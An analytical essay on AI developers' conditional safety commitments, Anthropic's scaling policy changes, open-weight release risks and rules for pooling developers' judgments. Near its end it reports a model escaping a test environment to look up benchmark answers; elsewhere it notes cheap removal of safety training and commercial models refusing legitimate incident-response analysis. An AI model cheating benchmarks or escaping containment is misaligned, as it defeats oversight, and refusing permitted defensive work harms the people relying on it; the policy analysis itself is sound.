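OpenAI's version, from April 2025, was the most detailed. OpenAI could lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirmed that another developer had released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It also had to judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information showing this. If every company followed this rule, safeguards could fall until they were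 only slightly stronger than the least careful developer's, and they could fall further if that developer lowered its own again. OpenAI overhauled its safety controls in 2026, so the clause may have changed since.

Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but still wrote that the social value of some measures is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". It also allowed itself to adjust its security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

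The other companies were vaguer. Meta counted a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Microsoft compared its models with existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compared its models with publicly available research and tools, which might include other companies' models.

### Does the total risk stay the same?

Anthropic and OpenAI justified these clauses by arguing that if a dangerous model is already available, strict safeguards on a second one achieve little. Williams and colleagues find this argument intuitively reasonable but show that it holds only under certain conditions.

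If a careless company has released a model that will help a terrorist with a biological weapon, a second company adds no risk by lowering its safeguards only if three things are true. The terrorist must know that the careless company's model can help. Switching to that model must be easy, although an open-weight model, for example, may require computers and skills that the terrorist doesn't have. And the two models together must be no more useful than one, which Williams and colleagues think is unlikely because models have different strengths. If 60% of attackers would find and use the careless company's model, the second company's safeguards still matter for the other 40%.

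These conditions describe misuse, where something like the weakest-link rule may hold. The argument is weaker for accidents such as dangerous medical advice, where the total-effort rule applies. It is probably weakest for loss of control, because each extra model brings its own risk. Williams and colleagues add that two escaped models might share code or make each other's behaviour worse.

A company also has to find out what its competitor has done, which is hard because companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. A competitor's safeguards may be invisible from outside, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to think poorly of them. The unilateralist's curse can then make competition worse. If several companies each estimate how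 careless a rival is, the one with the highest estimate will be the first to relax its own safeguards.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could then erode. In a race to the bottom, one defector lowers its safeguards and the others quickly follow. In the slower version, each company makes small reductions that look harmless on their own. If every reduction raised the total risk by 2%, thirty-five of them would double it. Each company could truthfully report that it had contributed little, and perhaps nobody would notice the increase unless someone was measuring the total risk.

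Other industries rarely reason like this. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Courts might not accept the argument either. If a worker develops cancer after exposure at five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause it, each owner can say that its own precautions would have changed nothing, but in some jurisdictions all five would still be liable.

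### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if its models reached the next level of capability before the necessary safeguards were ready. In May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

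From the start, there was a narrow exception under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any other developer passing, or being about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that this made all its commitments conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, many people took the promise to be binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

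Version 3.0 dropped the promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued, and repeats in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that the danger depends on all developers together. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

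Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with competitors. It said in its announcement that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold (Anthropic, 2026). For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It added that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections it would eventually need. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

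Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the change affects future ones. Williams and Freund describe it as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could relax them if its competitors were lax. Now it starts with weaker requirements and strengthens them if its competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic had committed to security strong enough to stop theft by states, but now recommends it for the whole industry instead.

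Anthropic has updated the policy four times since, most recently in July 2026. In April it clarified that it may pause development even where the policy doesn't require it. The latest version also makes it harder to use an argument from marginal risk without disclosing it. If Anthropic thinks that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but goes ahead partly because competitors' systems are dangerous anyway, it must publish what it knows about those competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve.

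An appendix to the policy, Appendix A, sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
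| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' protection, and delay if necessary |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

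The promise to delay while ahead resembles the leader's choice in *Racing to the precipice*, where a team can give up as much as its whole lead for safety, but no more. The table leaves out a close race against a careless competitor, the most dangerous case in the paper's model, and neither promise to delay applies there. One careless competitor with a highly capable AI model is enough to cancel the promise to match the others, however careful those others are. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it does not commit to doing so.

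### What the November threshold triggers

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

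On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met this threshold. In the filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about the direction of the company's research and the second is about a single model.

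The announcement alone doesn't trigger either promise to delay. Appendix A applies to models that Anthropic has or is about to have, and the filing doesn't identify any. Even if such a model is close, the promise to delay while ahead requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The public evidence suggests that one would. OpenAI's best model is roughly level with Anthropic's on Epoch's index, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about every competitor that has such a model or is about to have one. The promise to adopt a competitor's better safeguards never depended on the threshold, so it already applied.

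The threshold does have consequences under other parts of the policy. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep records of all its critical AI development, and use AI to search those records for threats from people and models. It must also obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), and may have been referring to these measures. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

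A company also largely decides for itself whether it has crossed such a line. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required doubling, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. If Anthropic finds it this hard to judge its own models with all the data, it will rarely have clear evidence about a competitor's models.

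### Racing to the top

Anthropic did slow down that month, although Appendix A gave it no obvious reason to. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

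Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in general releases, whereas the passage in Amodei's essay concerns training. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and would use its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be egregious and that someone inside the company would expose it. If the delay is real, a leading developer gave up several weeks of a small lead without waiting for its competitors to do the same, which the race models don't predict. The delay may not have hurt Anthropic much, since its shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

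Amodei (2026) believes that a careful developer can lead others to be more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may copy its practices to compete for staff. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, which is some public evidence for the idea. But companies that imitated Anthropic's promise to pause could also imitate its withdrawal of that promise.

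Williams and Freund worry about this. They also think that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, unlike a worrying report. Still, they came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first. They had never thought a pause likely, and they would rather a company admitted its limits than maintained a promise it wouldn't honour. They add that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. Amodei's essay goes some way toward that by proposing federal legislation.

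Other critics object to Anthropic's position in the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but observes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf also questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its competitors to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. Mowshowitz considers this a poor exchange because he thinks even the best current safety practices are woefully inadequate.

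Amodei considers stopping altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put rough numbers on the case against stopping alone. If the chance of a good outcome is 80% when Anthropic builds powerful AI first and 60% when anyone else does, and Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, then taking part raises the overall chance from 60% to about 67%. But if Anthropic's presence also makes everyone hurry, and hurrying lowers the chance by more than seven percentage points, a good outcome would be more likely without Anthropic in the race.

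The 20-point difference between Anthropic and its competitors is the weakest part of this argument. Every developer has reason to believe it is the careful one, and if the true difference were 5 points, taking part would be worth less than 2 points. The argument also compares racing only with stopping while others continue. If a pause by Anthropic had even a modest chance of persuading its competitors to slow down, that would count in favour of stopping. A company that has promised to slow down only when it is ahead or its competitors are careful gives those competitors less reason to slow down first.

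## Open-weight releases

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest unilateralist step in AI, because a developer can do it without any other developer's agreement and no developer can reverse it. A developer that weakens the safeguards on an online service to keep up with a rival can strengthen them again the next day, but it can't do this for a model whose weights it has published.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues note that open-weight release also makes a model's use harder to monitor, and that other companies' products may keep an old version's faults because nobody has to install a corrected one. The developer also cannot cut off anyone who misuses the model. Platforms such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters many casual users, but a determined person can get the model from someone who saved it. Licences are a weak substitute for control.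 Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta's licence terms prohibited military use, yet its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

Safety tests also lose much of their value. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a developer tests one version of its model. Other people can then fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), merge it with other models or connect it to tools, and nobody has to test the results. The developer must therefore judge the risks before release, using tests that can't fully settle its doubts. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes Krueger telling the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

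### Can one release cancel everyone else's restraint?

Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. The most permissive developer makes everyone else's caution pointless only if its published model is about as capable as the models others are withholding, users can remove its safeguards and have the means to run it, and no equally capable open model was already available.

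Open-weight models still trail closed ones. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites a later estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An attacker with the best open model in July could therefore do roughly what closed models released between December and March could do.

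Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 that month. British and American government testers had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps, according to the US standards agency NIST. The testers also set 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 never made the software run code of the model's choosing, whereas the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found a smaller gap, with K3 reaching a level on one difficult test that closed models first reached in early 2026.

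These comparisons may understate K3's value to criminals, because a model well behind the frontier can still be the best one they can use for an attack. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which the public versions keep on, so a criminal couldn't ordinarily get 28.5 steps out of them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations during the tests.

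Even when an open model has effective safeguards, users can often remove them cheaply. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, forty times as many, so altering it takes far more computing power and skill. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect mainly well-resourced groups to remove safeguards from models near the frontier. But a single such group can publish the altered model for everyone else to use.

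Running the model is a bigger obstacle. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, which puts K3 beyond nearly all individuals. Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Most people would rent access from a company that hosts an open model, which can be very cheap. The AI Security Institute estimated that a long simulated attack would cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at advertised prices, compared with $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus. However, a host can monitor its customers and cut them off, so renting restores some of the control that publication removed. Someone who wants to avoid oversight needs their own machines or a host that doesn't monitor its customers.

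The remaining condition, that no equal model is already available, now often fails. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 tied with K3 on Artificial Analysis' general index. When open models are this close, a new release does little to undo other developers' restraint, because an earlier release has already undone it. For the same reason, there would be little benefit if only one of these developers stopped releasing weights.

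On this evidence, withholding a model protects against misuse only until open-weight models catch up. A company that withholds a model with a new hacking ability can expect attackers to get something similar from an open model within roughly four to seven months. The delay helps if defenders use it to repair software. This time limit applies only to misuse. A company that declines to build a system because it might escape control still avoids the risk from that system, whatever anyone else publishes.

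### What Moonshot's restraint achieved

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model scored above GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index. Its hacking ability had grown steadily with further training. Maier (2026), summarising the announcement in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that Moonshot traced this growth to security material in the training data and to security tasks the model practised on. The company removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

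To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the model with a version that it had trained without the removal. Each had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The models received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

| Model | Tasks solved |
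|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of what the model would otherwise have gained over K3. A persistent attacker could also make up some of the difference. If attempts were independent, the released model would match the unfiltered version's score with four or five attempts per task instead of three. Extra attempts would probably help less than this, because the model will fail some tasks however many attempts it gets.

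How much protection the filtering gave depends on what attackers could already use. If they always choose the open model that is best at hacking, K3.1 Pro doesn't raise their success rate, because DeepSeek's model already solved 85.7% of the tasks. The unfiltered version would have raised it by 4.8 points. In that case, Moonshot prevented a small increase in risk, and only until someone publishes a better model. But attackers can also try both models. If the two models' failures were independent, at least one of them would solve 97% of the tasks, so even the filtered release would add nearly 12 points. The real gain is probably smaller, since similar models tend to fail on the same tasks.

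Filtering harmful examples out of training data usually works better than adding defences afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning. A user can't reactivate what a model never learned. Hacking is hard to filter out because it uses the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot's customers want. K3.1 Pro also builds on the original K3, so filtering its later training couldn't remove what K3 already knew.

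The 81% score may also understate the danger, because it applies to the model as Moonshot released it. An attacker could supply the missing material in a prompt or train the model on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement from an international meeting on AI safety, recommends testing open models under malicious fine-tuning but notes that developers rarely do so.

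Moonshot said it aimed to keep its open weights from extending the absolute frontier of hacking ability, which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that seldom gets a security review. Like the company clauses on competitors' models, this rule has a moving baseline. Moonshot's score rose from 33% to 81% in about three months, and the model was still behind the closed frontier. Under the rule, Moonshot could eventually release weights with almost any hacking ability, provided that a closed company had sold access to that ability first. The two releases wouldn't carry the same risk, because the closed company can watch for abuse and close accounts.

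The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 4 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Zhipu, another open developer also known as Z.ai, had held something back too. In August, it had let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access through its online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. These precautions would be more effective if DeepSeek and the other open developers also took them. Moonshot may have made that more likely by publishing its comparison, since competitors can copy the method and their customers can ask for the same figures.

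### Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding an AI model can also slow down defenders. To analyse this, Commey models a developer that already has an AI system useful for both attack and defence. The developer can offer it through a controlled service, give selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none.

Commey distinguishes three groups of users. If a developer withholds its system, sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute, perhaps by stealing one, buying access through an intermediary or using a foreign model. Defenders can look for substitutes too. Casual attackers mostly use whatever is freely available.

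Under restriction, sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ_S per year, and defenders at a rate of λ_D. For each group, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of finding a substitute within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ_S is 0.95 and λ_D is 0.70, so attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years.

Withholding the weights gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. At the baseline rates, attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute after a year, and defenders have a 50% chance. Publishing the weights at the start would raise both chances to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders. So if the system is equally useful to both groups, publishing helps defenders more.

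This doesn't show that publishing is better. Casual attackers would probably have found no substitute, so they gain the full 100 points. The ordering reverses if defenders have better alternatives. With λ_S at 0.2 and λ_D at 1.5, publishing adds 3.7 times as much capability for sophisticated attackers as for defenders.

In a simplified version of the model, publishing becomes better than withholding once the attackers' rate passes a threshold:

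λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

Here ρ is the model's discount rate, 0.35 a year in the baseline, and θ is the net annual loss that publishing would cause if sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute, divided by the annual harm those attackers would do with the system. If they would do 100 units of harm a year, and publishing would bring a net benefit of 40 units from everything else, after subtracting casual misuse and irreversible losses, the net loss is 60. θ is then 0.6 and the threshold is 0.525, so publishing is better if attackers would find a substitute in less than 1.9 years on average. If the net benefit is only 10 units, they would have to find one in less than about four months on average. If casual misuse and irreversible losses outweigh the other benefits, no threshold exists and withholding is always better.

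A head start for selected defenders works only if they deploy protection before attackers find a substitute or the developer publishes the weights. In the baseline, defenders need about five months on average to deploy protection, and a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time. A twelve-day head start, the gap between when K3.1 Pro launched and when its weights were published, would succeed 8% of the time. Those twelve days didn't give selected defenders a head start over attackers, because Moonshot's online service was open to the public.

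Commey also ran a fuller version of the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases when Commey narrowed the range and in 32.3% when he widened it. Each policy can be best under some plausible conditions, so neither side can win the debate by pointing to delay alone.

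Safeguards obstructed defenders during the response to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code, so the staff completed the analysis with Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Nobody has measured how much the refusals delayed the analysis. Developers could also use narrower remedies than publishing weights, such as giving vetted emergency teams a private copy of a model or letting them use its online service with fewer refusals.

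Commey's model assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. This is doubtful for AI, because the easiest substitute is often another developer's open-weight model, which becomes available to both on the same day. If most substitutes arrive that way, both sides find them at nearly the same rate, and withholding a model gives neither side much advantage. Attackers would still have ways to get models that defenders lack, such as theft, and the groups with the most computing power could use a new model soonest.

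The rates also depend on what other developers publish. In the first example above, withholding is better if attackers would otherwise wait three years for a substitute, but publishing is better if they would wait eighteen months. A release that shortens the wait from three years to eighteen months therefore makes publishing the better policy for every other developer with a similar system, even if the release was itself a mistake.

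### The danger of too few vendors

In July 2026 more than 270 organisations signed an open letter in favour of open weights, and Dario Amodei wrote a reply. The wider dispute is about power as well as security. If only a few companies control the best models, they can raise prices, refuse customers or withdraw a service that hospitals and governments rely on. A government could pressure those companies, and a single breach or failure could affect everyone at once. Tse and colleagues list the spread of power among the main benefits of open weights, along with outside scrutiny, safety research, and access for people in poorer countries.

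Commey's simulations include the danger of concentration as a possible one-off loss from a failure of controlled access. Controlled access was the best policy in 25.8% of cases when that loss was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in only 12.7% when it was in the highest quarter. Someone very worried about concentration can therefore reasonably favour publication even if it makes misuse more common.

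Open weights make people less dependent on developers for access to existing models, but do much less to help them make new ones. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer does. But having K3.1 Pro doesn't enable the hospital to train the next model, and few organisations have the chips to run even K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, their existing models would remain available but would soon fall behind.

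Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in July that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". Anthropic has favoured regulation that becomes stricter as models become more capable. Such rules can apply equally to open and closed models, but they would probably restrict open ones sooner, because an open developer can't add monitoring or tighter safeguards after release.

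Critics of open weights also doubt that wide access favours defenders. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender must guard against all of them. Zhang adds that early polling of experts suggests attackers may have the advantage for now. Commey compares the problem with cheap drones in Ukraine, which helped the weaker side at first. That advantage eroded once both sides had them, and defending against them became expensive.

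Closed and open developers both have money at stake. A closed developer earns subscription revenue by restricting access, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. An open developer can use a free model to undercut a competitor's product or to make its own technology the standard, while the harm from misuse falls on other people. Either side's arguments may still be right, but the policy it prefers is not good evidence of what is best for the public.

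The *Singapore Consensus* takes a middle position. It says that publishing the weights of some models might enable serious misuse, even with safeguards, while keeping others closed might concentrate a great deal of power. Developers therefore have to decide model by model, and they need some way to tell the two kinds apart.

### Rules for deciding what to publish

Tse and colleagues wrote the most detailed rules for open developers. Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, and Zhipu. It sorts models into three zones:

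| Zone | Level of risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone strips out the safeguards | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable with extra precautions | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted users |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line" for a severe harm | Suspend the release |

A model's zone depends on where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Developers should judge its abilities by the most that a skilled attacker could get out of the weights. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. A model could move from yellow to green without changing, once the people at risk had repaired their software or prepared in other ways. This gives developers a reason to delay publication even when they expect to publish eventually.

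Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That seems too confident. Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. If a more capable open model had a dangerous tendency of this kind, its developer couldn't correct the copies people had already downloaded. Tse and colleagues themselves warn that a flaw in a popular open model can spread through many products and make them fail together.

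A more basic difficulty is that each developer classifies its own models, so the unilateralist's curse still applies. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them mistakenly publishes a model that belongs in the red zone. A shared framework helps if it makes such errors smaller. Zhang proposes that developers specify in advance which attackers they are considering, using six attributes that include technical skill, money and available time. Two developers might disagree about a model only because one is imagining a lone amateur and the other a well-funded group. Describing attackers in the same terms would reveal that difference before either developer published anything.

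Toh and Jain would have regulators, rather than developers, place each system in one of three tiers. The tier would depend on the system's capability, its autonomy, the fields where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. If these indicated different tiers, the highest would apply. Simple systems for learning could be fully open. Frontier systems would never be available for download, and only vetted organisations could use them.

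Under such a rule, what gets released would depend on the most permissive country instead of the most permissive developer. As Commey points out, American controls on chips may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. Chinese rules for public AI services can't recall copies that people abroad have downloaded. Even if a government bound every developer on its territory, or merged them into one project, its citizens would still be exposed to models that companies elsewhere chose to publish.

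## One judgment or many

Five developers who disagree about a step could, instead of letting the most optimistic one go ahead, leave the decision to one of them, take a majority vote, or average their estimates of its value and act if the average is positive. Consolidation under a single head resembles the first option. Voting and averaging don't require a merger, but developers must be willing to accept a result they disagree with.

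### Four rules for five estimates

Each developer has a 15.9% chance of mistaking the same harmful step as before for a good one, given V* = −1 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.

The step happens 58% of the time if anyone may act, as before, but 16% of the time if one judge decides, since that is how often the judge is wrong.

A majority vote goes wrong only if at least three developers make the mistake together. There are ten ways to choose three developers out of five, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five:

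10 × 0.159³ × 0.841² + 5 × 0.159⁴ × 0.841 + 0.159⁵ = 3%

Averaging lets high and low errors cancel. The average of five independent errors has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.447. The step looks good only if the average is too high by more than 1, which is 2.24 standard deviations. This happens about 1% of the time.

For a good step, with V* = +1, the mistake is to hold back, which almost never happens if anyone may act. The other three rules treat good and bad steps alike, so their error rates stay the same:

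| Who decides | Takes the bad step | Misses the good step | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| One judge | 16% | 16% | 0.34 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | 0.47 |
| Average of all five | 1% | 1% | 0.49 |

The last column assumes that good and bad steps are equally common. A group that never made a mistake would gain 0.50.

A single judge removes the curse, because the judge is as likely to miss a good step as to take a bad one. But relying on one judge discards four other estimates that are just as informative. To do as well as the average of all five estimates, the judge would need errors less than half as large as everyone else's. The head of a merged project might manage this by seeing all the evidence that the separate developers had kept to themselves. But if the job goes to whichever developer most favors the step, the decision again depends on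 the highest estimate, and the rate returns to 58%.

The average does slightly better than the vote here, but it is easier to distort. Suppose four developers estimate the value of a step at −1.4, −1.1, −0.9 and −0.6, and a fifth reports +5, either by mistake or because it wants the step to go ahead. The average is +0.2, so the group acts, although a vote would have rejected the step by four to one. Bostrom and colleagues note that a majority vote in effect uses the median estimate, which a single outlier can hardly move. But a vote ignores how strongly developers feel, so it approves a step that three of them mildly favour even if the other two have found something that alarms them.

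### When the errors are shared

So far we have assumed that developers' errors are independent, but in practice developers read the same papers and rely on similar tests. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so that half the variance in each developer's error comes from a shared source, such as a misleading benchmark.

The chance that at least one of them takes the bad step then falls from 58% to 41%, because five overlapping opinions are less likely to include an unusually optimistic one. But averaging also cancels less of the error. The variance of the average is 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, which gives a standard deviation of 0.77, so using the average now leads to the bad step about 10% of the time instead of 1%. The vote leads to it about 11% of the time, and relying on the single judge still does so 16% of the time.

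Asking more developers would barely help. Averaging doesn't cancel the half of the error that they share, so developers who acted on the average of even several hundred estimates would take the bad step about 8% of the time. With errors this similar, many judgments are only a little better than one, and some other advantage of a merger, such as tighter security, could outweigh that small benefit.

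A shared bias is worse. If all five overvalue every step by 1, the bias works like the private gain considered earlier, so a single judge takes a step worth −1 half the time. Taking a majority vote or averaging their estimates does no better. If the bias is 1.5, pooling does harm. A single judge takes the bad step 69% of the time, but a group that uses its average estimate takes it 87% of the time, because averaging reduces the random errors that sometimes lead a single judge to hold back.

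### How far people at the labs disagree

Public estimates of catastrophic risk vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the chance at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, Dario Amodei at 10–25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found the field, at 10–20%. Yann LeCun calls any figure a wild guess but thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

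These five opinions also show how much the choice of rule matters. If we guess that LeCun's remark means 1% and take the midpoint of each range, the mean is 31% and the median is 17.5%. Without Yampolskiy, the mean drops to 13%. The five also aren't answering quite the same question, since some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

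The disagreement became public in September 2026. In a resignation post quoted by TechSpot (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He thought senior employees were more worried. In his account, many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but felt locked in a race. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reported an Anthropic researcher's estimate for the next decade. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

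The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a general slowdown that month. Martindale (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, dismissed the worries, as did the US President and the Chinese authorities. Supporters of open weights were also less keen on slowing down.

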